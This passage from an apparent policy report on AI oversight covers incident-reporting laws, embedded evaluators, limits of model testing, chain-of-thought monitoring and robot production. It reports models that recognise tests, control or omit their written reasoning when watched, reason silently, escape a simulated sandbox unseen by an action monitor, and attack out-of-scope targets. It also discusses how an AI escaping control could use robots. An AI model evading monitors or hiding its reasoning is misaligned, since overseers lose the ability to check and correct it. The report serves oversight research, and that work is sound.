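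| RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | Safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU has the strongest powers of inspection. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints, and ask for access to the source code. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, sets tighter deadlines for a first report: two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days for a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

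For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. A single violation of California's SB 53 would cost it at most $1 million, less than half an hour's revenue, so the law relies much more on publicity and companies' willingness to comply.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer writes both the assessment and the summary. The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception counts if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into another company's servers without hurting anybody or deceiving its developer,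 the break-in might not qualify.

The Carnegie report on SB 53's first year treats the law as a way to produce evidence. Singer and colleagues argue that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. Requiring companies to disclose their risk practices should give lawmakers better evidence to act on. A year after the law passed, however, California still had to settle basic questions, including how detailed a company's published safety framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, strengthen the supply of evaluators and prepare for AI that automates its own development.

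In the autumn, California Governor Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require companies to admit embedded evaluators and whether it should define an adequate audit. He published recommendations in November, but lawmakers would still have to act on them.

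Illinois has gone further than California's original law by requiring audits. That requirement could make audits shallower. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator behind both of California's auditor laws, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent audits done for show. Both could be right, since how thorough an audit is depends heavily on whether the law specifies what the auditor must be allowed to see.

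### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea on 12 September 2026 as a way to check that companies were slowing down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

Six days later Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe a model during training, follow decisions about releasing it and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, or settled who should pay them.

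For now, Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The companies already had a commercial relationship. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that they had formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.

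On the day Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter saying that independent evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with AI developers and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture clearly fails the first condition. It earns money by installing Claude for its clients, so it has a reason not to alarm those clients, though that doesn't make its findings wrong. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the deal isn't exclusive and that Anthropic promised to name more evaluators.

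Anthropic was also talking to METR, which would use its own funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even unpaid work can depend on the company's goodwill. METR charged no fee to review whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her that they have to be careful, "because we want them to let us back in".

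OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developer, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and how well the company monitors its models.
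- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo can study unreleased models, versions saved partway through training, and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. One claim it will check is that models have not tried to subvert their developer during internal use. Nobody could check this from outside the company.

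It is still less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

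*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms under which Apollo will publish two reports, which are better than a simple company veto. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can report what it learns in conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or there is independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A government reading the report would then at least know where to send its own inspectors, provided it had inspectors with the power to enter OpenAI's premises.

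### The dismissals at OpenAI

Talking to outside evaluators was already a sensitive subject at OpenAI. On 1 October the company confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information (Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026)). Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI let METR and another group, Redwood Research, into its offices for six days for that investigation.

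Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that managers told him he was being fired over how he had communicated with METR, but they gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

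Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies the leak and called the stated reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a joint letter, the three said former colleagues had become afraid to speak freely, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators (ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026)).

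OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* (2026). They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They also said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that the company had never dismissed anyone for that, and that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. OpenAI signed those contracts the following month with four assessors, including METR, so Korbak's fear that it would use the dismissals to pull back from METR has not come true so far.

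The public can't tell which account of the dismissals is right, because OpenAI keeps its evidence private and the researchers describe conversations that left no written record. Other employees can't tell much better. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and may say as little as possible to an assessor even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with the right authority inside the company. The list does not include private evaluators. Legislators could add accredited evaluators to it, which would protect employees who speak to them and clarify what companies may still keep secret.

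### Six assessors and a large laboratory

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, a much older model, which is about 48 for each Apollo assessor. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert in every kind of job on the development team, because otherwise some jobs can't be audited. Six people can't cover that many jobs, though Apollo has sensibly limited itself to a few questions.

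AI agents make the mismatch much larger. Six people have about 520 working days between them in four months. If the average OpenAI researcher directs nearly six days' worth of agent work a day, 100 researchers' agents do more than 520 days' worth of work in a single day. Apollo could use AI to read the logs, but would then need to know how much it could trust that AI.

The pool of experts is also small, and people move between organisations. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge to places that need it, but they also mean that an assessor may be examining a future employer. OpenAI's programme tries to reduce this risk with conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

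### What a model test can show

A test shows the least a model can do. A model that breaks into a practice network can break into others of that kind, but failure doesn't prove that it can't. The testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, and a more skilled user might later succeed with the same model. The developer's post-training can also hide a skill without removing it, for example by training the model to refuse requests it could carry out. Inspectors therefore need versions without the refusals, and enough computing power to let the model try many times.

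Tests of behaviour have a different limit. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of tasks, the chance that *n* independent tests all look clean is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that misbehaved in 0.3% of tasks would pass 1,000 tests in a row about 5% of the time. So 1,000 clean tests are good evidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%, if the tests resemble real work. If a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day, they could still misbehave in up to 3,000 of them.

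Small changes to a test can greatly alter the result. When AISI placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, it completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The rate fell substantially when the researchers told the model that anything not listed was out of bounds. Customers will write both kinds of instruction, so neither version of the test gives the real rate.

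A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. If it recognises a share *g* of tests and behaves well in all of those, testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of (1 − *g*) × *p* instead of the true rate *p*, however many tests they ran. With invented values of 90% for *g* and 1% for *p*, they would find one case of misbehaviour in 1,000 tests, while the same number of real uses would produce ten.

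There is some evidence of this. Researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, says that such recognition is no longer visible in newer models.

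*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI that drew on interviews with 25 experts, warns that models can tell when they are being tested, which already threatens the validity of some audits. OpenAI made a similar point on 3 December and advised making tests as realistic as possible, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. The company combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use, and AI agents that search for failures. The agents can find problems that nobody thought to test for, but they can't show how often those problems occur in practice. One of the best arguments for embedded evaluators is that they could compare all three kinds of evidence.

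### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called the chain of thought, can reveal a plan that the action alone would not. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors included the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, described monitoring this text as a valuable but possibly fragile opportunity for oversight. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, found that monitors that read the reasoning catch more than those that see only the actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

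AISI defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence (*Technical primer* (2026)). Reading a model's chain of thought helps a monitor only if the model needs to write its reasoning down and doesn't control what that reasoning reveals. Both conditions have weakened during 2026.

In March the second condition seemed safe. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking could follow instructions about the content of its own reasoning only 0.3% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. By September GPT-6 Astra could do this 60.9% of the time, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, Financial Express reports. These three figures can be compared with each other, but not with the March figure, because it is for longer passages, which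 are harder to control.

When researchers told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote down much less of it. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI counted about half as many serious warnings for Astra as for its predecessor. Astra may well behave better, but warnings would also halve if it behaved just as badly and the monitors caught half as much of the bad behaviour. To attribute the fall to better behaviour, OpenAI would need to show that the detection rate held steady.

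AISI measured how much reasoning models can do without writing it down, where a monitor that reads the chain of thought can't detect it. Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested earlier managed only problems that would take six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study.

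In another experiment, AISI tested whether models could leave a simulated closed environment without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest environment, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it succeeded in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every case that required the most complicated actions. Better-built environments should therefore help monitors even as models improve.

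These figures come from *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that many of the properties that oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. *Loss of Oversight* had listed more than twenty ways this could happen. For example, future models might store memories as numbers that people can't read, or keep changing their weights while in use, so that the model in use would no longer be the one an inspector had tested.

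Inspectors could look inside the model instead. Simple programs called probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, already run in a few products. Taylor and colleagues consider the more advanced methods promising but too immature to make up for what monitors are losing elsewhere. These methods also require access to the model's weights, so an inspector can use them only where the developer or the law allows it.

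## Robots and the factories that build them

Some AI models control machines as well as producing text and code, so a monitor might want to watch robot makers too. In some ways robots are easier to watch than models, because they are heavy, are built in factories and carry serial numbers. It is much harder to tell what a robot will do, because that depends on software its owner can replace.

### Whether a dangerous system needs robots

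Today's AI systems rely on people to run power stations, replace failed chips and build data centres. A system that escaped its developer's control would need those people, and they could cut off its power. If robots did this work, the system might keep running without human help. On this view, the number of capable robots is a measure of how much leverage people still have, so a monitor should track it closely.

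The opposing view is that an AI system could do enormous harm long before it had robots. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only a network connection. If a model guided an amateur through making a pathogen, the amateur would do the physical work. A model could also pay people to work for it or trick them into doing so. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, expect the automation of industry to begin with AI systems directing human workers. Their paper *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes this as the first of three phases.

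The second view is more convincing for early detection. A monitor who waited for large numbers of robots would miss cyberattacks, biological weapons and most other dangers that need only a computer and a few helpers. Robots matter more for how long people could still shut a system down. Where they work also matters, because 50 robots that can maintain a power station would add more to an AI system's independence than 50,000 that guide visitors round theme parks.

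### The industrial explosion

*The industrial explosion* (Forethought, 2025) sets out the main argument for watching robot production. Industry can't grow much faster than its workforce allows, and people take about twenty years to raise and educate. If AI systems did the thinking and robots did the manual work, factories could build their own workers. Those robots would build more factories, mines and power plants, which would be used to make more robots. Output would keep doubling, and the doublings would come faster as the designs improved.

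Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the cognitive work people do.) He uses input-output tables for American industry, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how much equipment and material it takes to make more equipment when labour is free. According to Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, he gets roughly annual doubling even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

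A simplified version of the calculation has only two quantities. If an economy's equipment is worth *K* and produces new equipment worth *Y* each year, after replacing whatever wears out, then

growth rate *g* = *Y* / *K*

doubling time = ln 2 / *g*

For the stock of equipment to double in a year, *g* must be about 0.69. Every $100 of equipment must therefore produce new equipment at a rate of about $69 a year, and all of the new equipment must immediately be used to produce more.

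Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for much faster growth, with output doubling every week. In their second phase, machines can copy themselves without human help, and in their third, factories build objects with atomic precision, which nobody can do on an industrial scale today.

How often a monitor needs to count robots depends on which of these rates occurs. Makers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and reaching 10 million a year would take just over nine doublings. If production doubled every year, that would take a little over nine years, and annual counts would give plenty of notice. If it doubled every week, the whole increase would take about two months and could happen between two annual counts.

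History gives the argument some support. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years among foragers, about every thousand years among farmers and every fifteen years since industry began. Farming shortened the doubling time by a factor of 250, and industry by a factor of nearly 70. Going from fifteen years to one would be a smaller jump than either, but two earlier transitions are weak evidence for predicting a third.

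*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, provides the best check against real factories. It examines what happened when demand for a complicated product suddenly soared. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to become an industry, even with huge government spending. In the cases most like robotics, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

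Building a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West, although converting an existing car plant can take less than a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for humanoids exploded at the end of 2027, production of 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think anything above 15 million would need unusual luck.

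They mostly set aside robots that build robots and assume that ordinary human managers run everything, so their study can't refute Forethought's later phases. It does suggest that the first few waves of growth would be slow enough for a monitor to see. The later phases depend on robots taking over nearly every job in the supply chain. If even one vital machine still needed people to repair it, the number of people able to do so would limit everything else.

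Current robots are a long way from that. Relatively few humanoids do economically valuable work, according to *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. Denain and Rivière say people buy most humanoids for research or marketing.

### How many robots there are, and where

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, keeps the longest-running count of industrial robots. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025 and had 5 million in use, according to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%, followed by the United States with almost 38,500, Japan with about 36,200, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with just under 25,000. The IFR expects yearly installations to grow steadily rather than explosively, reaching 806,000 in 2029.

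Most of these robots are arms that stay in one place. Companies that want machines to move goods or clean floors buy what the industry calls professional service robots. Makers shipped almost 250,000 of those in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, the largest use, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026).

Denain and Rivière's estimates cover a wider range of machines, including household ones.

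| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoids are growing fastest, but from such a small base that the trend is a poor guide to future numbers. Extending the trend to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids, while the research firm Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000 in 2030.

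Nobody seems to know exactly how many humanoid robots makers are shipping. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three figures for the first half of 2026: Smart Analytics counted 19,100 worldwide, Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 worldwide, and a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put the Chinese total above 40,000. That exceeds the 38,000 that Counterpoint counted worldwide over nine months.

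Estimates of humanoid robot sales differ by a factor of two, even though the makers want publicity for their sales. Different definitions of a humanoid may explain part of the gap. A monitor would need the makers' own serial numbers to get a more accurate count.

The counts are much more consistent about where the robots come from. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). In the third quarter, AgiBot had 28.8% of the market, Unitree 26.1% and UBTECH 19.8%, and the top five makers had 85%, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The Chinese government alone could therefore register nearly every new humanoid, and a monitor without its cooperation would see very few of them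 being built.

Production of ordinary industrial robots is less concentrated. Chinese makers supplied 195,000 of the 354,000 installed in China in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

### Gears, magnets and chips

A monitor could also count robot parts, much as it could use memory shipments to check how many AI chips are made. Denain and Rivière calculated how many humanoids the world could build each year if makers of each part sold their whole output to robot companies.

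| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Gears for heavily loaded joints, such as thighs | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | Gears common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | Compact gears for wrists and fingers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | Measure the turning force at a joint | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | Turn a motor's rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million |
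| Servo motors | Move the joints precisely | 4.5 million |

Reducers, which trade a motor's speed for turning force, are the scarcest parts. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so production is limited to about 500,000 robots a year. The limit would be lower for robots with complex hands, which need more reducers. The current version of Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 motorised joints in each hand.

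Reducers therefore limit mass production, but tracking them is a poor way to catch a small secret factory. A plant making 10,000 humanoids a year would need 60,000 planetary reducers, or 2% of world output. Other industries buy the same parts, so a monitor could easily overlook an order of that size. Denain and Rivière also point out that reducers "are not semiconductors". Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres, a thousand times coarser than the nanometres of chipmaking, and don't need clean rooms. New Chinese suppliers are already entering the market.

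Robot motors usually contain strong magnets made with rare earth metals. China dominates the supply of these metals and has used access to them to win concessions from other countries, according to Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026). So magnets are a bottleneck for anyone outside China, but the Chinese government controls the supply and would have little reason to use that control to monitor its own robot makers.

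Of all the parts in a robot, the onboard chip comes closest to being a bottleneck like the one for advanced AI. Reuters reports that Unitree has partnered with Nvidia to use its Blackwell chip as the "brain" of a robot, and a chip registry could cover that chip like any other. But the chip is a bottleneck only for robots that need a powerful computer on board. Robots that do simple work can run on much weaker chips or take instructions from a distant server that does the computing. None of the mechanical parts is as narrow a bottleneck as the machines that print advanced chips.

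Mechanical parts might matter less in the long run. A reader commenting on *The industrial explosion* suggests that AI systems could grow machines from living tissue, since fruit flies can double their biomass in one to three days and need no worldwide supply chain. This is speculation, but monitoring that tracked only mechanical parts would miss such machines.

### What a factory visit can't show

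Very large robot factories would be hard to hide. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid plant makes about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, so making 10 million a year would take 110 million square feet, or about 10 square kilometres. That is around 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The factories would also employ 40,000 to 120,000 people, many of whom could talk to an inspector.

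A plant making 10,000 robots a year would cover about 10,000 square metres, roughly the size of an ordinary warehouse, and would not need the large cooling equipment that makes a data centre easy to spot. Some robots hardly need a factory at all. Ukraine's production of small attack drones started in artisans' workshops and grew to more than 2 million a year.

Even with full access to every robot factory, inspectors could count the robots, weigh them and measure how much they can lift, but they couldn't tell what the robots were for. A missile is clearly a weapon, but the same humanoid robot could stack shelves for a supermarket or carry explosives for an army. The standard definition of an industrial robot, which the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) uses, includes the words "reprogrammable" and "multipurpose".

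Some physical features are still worth checking. A robot with a built-in gun mount is suspicious, and so is one that can work for weeks without a person to charge or repair it. Inspectors could also check whether the emergency stop cuts the power directly or only sends a request to the software.

Someone other than the owner may also control a robot. *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters*, from The Decoder, summarises several security flaws that the US government has cited. In early 2026, one flaw gave outsiders access to thousands of robots in people's homes, including live video and floor plans. Another would have let an attacker take over certain humanoids and use them to look for others nearby, which could have created a self-spreading network of hijacked robots. In 2025, researchers found an apparent backdoor in some Chinese robot dogs that gave full access to their cameras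 and controls. These flaws show that outsiders could take over robots, though not that any AI system has done so.

### A warehouse fleet that changes overnight

A warehouse might use 500 wheeled robots to carry shelves to human packers. Inspectors might have visited the factory that made the robots, and a national register might list every one. A careless manager, a criminal or an AI agent with access to the company's computers could still replace the fleet's control software with a version that ignores the packers' instructions.

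| Source of information | What the monitor knows already | What the monitor sees next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Factory visit | Size, speed, sensors, how the emergency stop works | Nothing new |
| Register of machines | Model, serial number, owner, address | Nothing new |
| Log of software updates | The approved version on each robot | An unapproved version on 500 robots, and the time it arrived |
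| Records from the control server | Normal orders and who can give them | Unusual orders, and the account that sent them |

After the alarm, the monitor would know from the factory visit whether a person could still stop the robots by hand. Officials could use the register to see whom to call, and to find similar fleets if a flaw in that model had let the intruder in.

Only the update log and the server records would reveal the change itself. The log would be reliable only if each robot reported a hash of its software and had a protected chip to stop new software from sending the old hash. Robots could also refuse any update that lacked the maker's digital signature. That would stop many intruders, but not one who had stolen the signing key or worked for the maker.

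An intruder might change the control server's orders without changing the robots' own software, so the update log would look normal. If the server gets its plans from an AI model that the warehouse rents from another company, the important change might be in that model, in a different country. The monitor would have to trace the orders back to that model and test it, with the same difficulties as any other model test.

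An alarm wouldn't prove that anything dangerous had happened, because companies update their software all the time. If a monitor watched 10,000 fleets and each changed its software every two weeks, it would receive about 700 alarms a day. It could test each new version in a simulated warehouse, but a program that behaves well in a simulation can still behave badly on a real floor. It would take less work to examine only changes that removed a safety limit or let the robots do a new kind of work.

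It also makes sense to start with the fleets that could do the most damage. Shelf-carrying robots can injure people and block exits, but they would be hard to use for mass harm. Robots in weapons plants, power stations and laboratories that handle dangerous germs deserve much closer attention, and there are far fewer of them.

### Rules for robots

No government checks robot factories for signs of a dangerous AI system, and nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for doing so. The eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus on chips, training and research. Existing rules for robots deal with accidents, spying and trade, but a monitoring body could reuse parts of them.

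Machinery law is the oldest of these. Makers have to assess a machine's risks before they sell it, and the law is usually based on the assumption that those risks stay much the same afterwards. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, partly addresses later changes. It requires machines to record new versions of safety software installed after the sale and to keep that record for five years. In the warehouse example, a monitor could use the record if the intruder had changed the safety software, but not if the intruder had changed only the robots' tasks.

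Drone rules offer a precedent for tracking machines in use. Owners in the United States must register most drones heavier than 250 grams, and those drones have to broadcast an identity number, their position, and the position of the operator or take-off point. Police can then find whoever is flying a drone near an airport. The broadcast doesn't reveal what the drone's software will do next, and a criminal can switch it off. A similar rule for ground robots would also raise privacy problems, because many of them work inside homes.

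International export controls cover only a few special types of robot, such as those hardened against radiation, so they do little to track ordinary ones. But controls on AI chips could affect robots that carry a powerful processor.

China has gone furthest in identifying individual machines. On 22 May 2026, a committee under its industry ministry launched a register of humanoid robots, according to Global Times' *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry*. Each robot gets a 29-digit code for its country, maker, model and serial number, and makers can't sell or deploy a humanoid in China without one, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026). By the end of May, more than 100 companies had registered over 28,000 robots. If the ministry published yearly totals, it could settle the argument about how many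 humanoids there are.

The register mainly tracks hardware. A repairer who replaces a key part must get permission, link the robot to its ID code again and retest it, according to Xinhua in June. The platform also records joint wear, accuracy of movement, battery health and how owners use the robot, according to News Ghana's *China Launches Digital ID System for All Humanoid Robots*. These records would help investigators after an accident, but the register would be much more useful against dangerous AI if the ministry also required a record of every software version and included industrial arms, which vastly outnumber humanoids.

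The United States has mostly tried to keep foreign robots out. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that threatens national security, which blocks the sale of new models. According to the FCC, the decision was based on a security finding that foreign intelligence services or other attackers could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to spy on Americans.

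The rule covers robots that move on the ground, sense their surroundings, connect to a network and weigh more than about two kilograms, so it includes robot vacuum cleaners as well as humanoids. It exempts fixed industrial arms, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews. The FCC says shops can keep selling models that already had approval, and that the rule doesn't restrict federal purchases. The rule also doesn't address dangerous robots made in the United States.

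Foreign makers can ask for an exemption if they disclose their ownership, suppliers and manufacturing, and promise to move some production to the United States. By late October at least seven companies had one, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). The applications give the government detailed information about some robot supply chains, which would be useful to a monitor. But several exemptions cover a whole family of products, so the maker can add related models without applying separately for each.

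The American rules are also stricter about parts than about software. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that in November the FCC granted its first waiver for a hardware change to an already approved robot. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that approved robots can keep receiving software updates until at least January 2029. Allowing updates is sensible, since a robot whose security flaws can't be fixed stays open to attack. But a monitor worried about AI would want a record of each update, because a new program can change what a robot does far more than a new gearbox can.

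## Whether the alarm would come in time

A log of software updates might show within minutes that 500 warehouse robots were running an unapproved program, but this is useful only if somebody can still stop them. Warning time runs out when nobody can stop the danger any more, so an alarm comes in time if

warning time > time to confirm + time to decide + time to stop

It is hard to say when the warning time for an AI model ends. A developer may test a finished model for months before anyone uses it for harm. But anyone with the weights can copy them to another country in hours, so a cautious monitor would count only the time until training ends.

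### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency has the same problem with missing plutonium and uses two figures to deal with it. The first is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* explains that the figure allows for losses in processing, so it differs from a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction.

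The second figure is the longest time the agency should take to notice that a significant quantity is missing. It should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency assumes that the state already has the secret facilities, has tested its methods and has assembled the rest of the bomb.

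On those assumptions, plutonium metal could become bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, plutonium in spent reactor fuel in one to three months, and low-enriched uranium in three to twelve months. The agency's "timeliness goals" are one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that are not in spent fuel, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. So a well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts before inspectors noticed, even if they met their one-month goal.

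The agency has also tended to put more weight on accounting for all the material over a period, usually a year, than on catching a sudden diversion quickly, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017). An AI monitor would probably need the opposite priority, because a large cluster can finish a training run long before a yearly accounting is due.

### Training times and inspection intervals

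The AI equivalent of a significant quantity would be the amount of compute at which nobody could rule out a dangerous system. This threshold would need frequent revision because the compute needed for a given ability may fall tenfold in a year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes.

Compute also accumulates, so a small cluster can match a large one if it runs for longer. The number of chips that a monitor can't afford to miss therefore depends on how often it looks:

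*N* = *F* / (*v* × *T*)

Here *F* is the size of the training run in FLOP, *v* is the useful speed of one chip and *T* is the time between checks. With H100s at 4 × 10^14 operations a second and monthly checks, *N* is about 96,000 chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP and 960 for a run of 10^24. With yearly checks, *N* falls to about 7,900 for the larger run and 79 for the smaller one.

The next table shows how long a hidden cluster would need. The estimates are pessimistic, like those of nuclear inspectors, and assume that the developer has already prepared its code, data and staff.

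| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

If a run starts at a random moment, the chance that a scheduled check falls during it is the run's length divided by the interval between checks, up to 100%.

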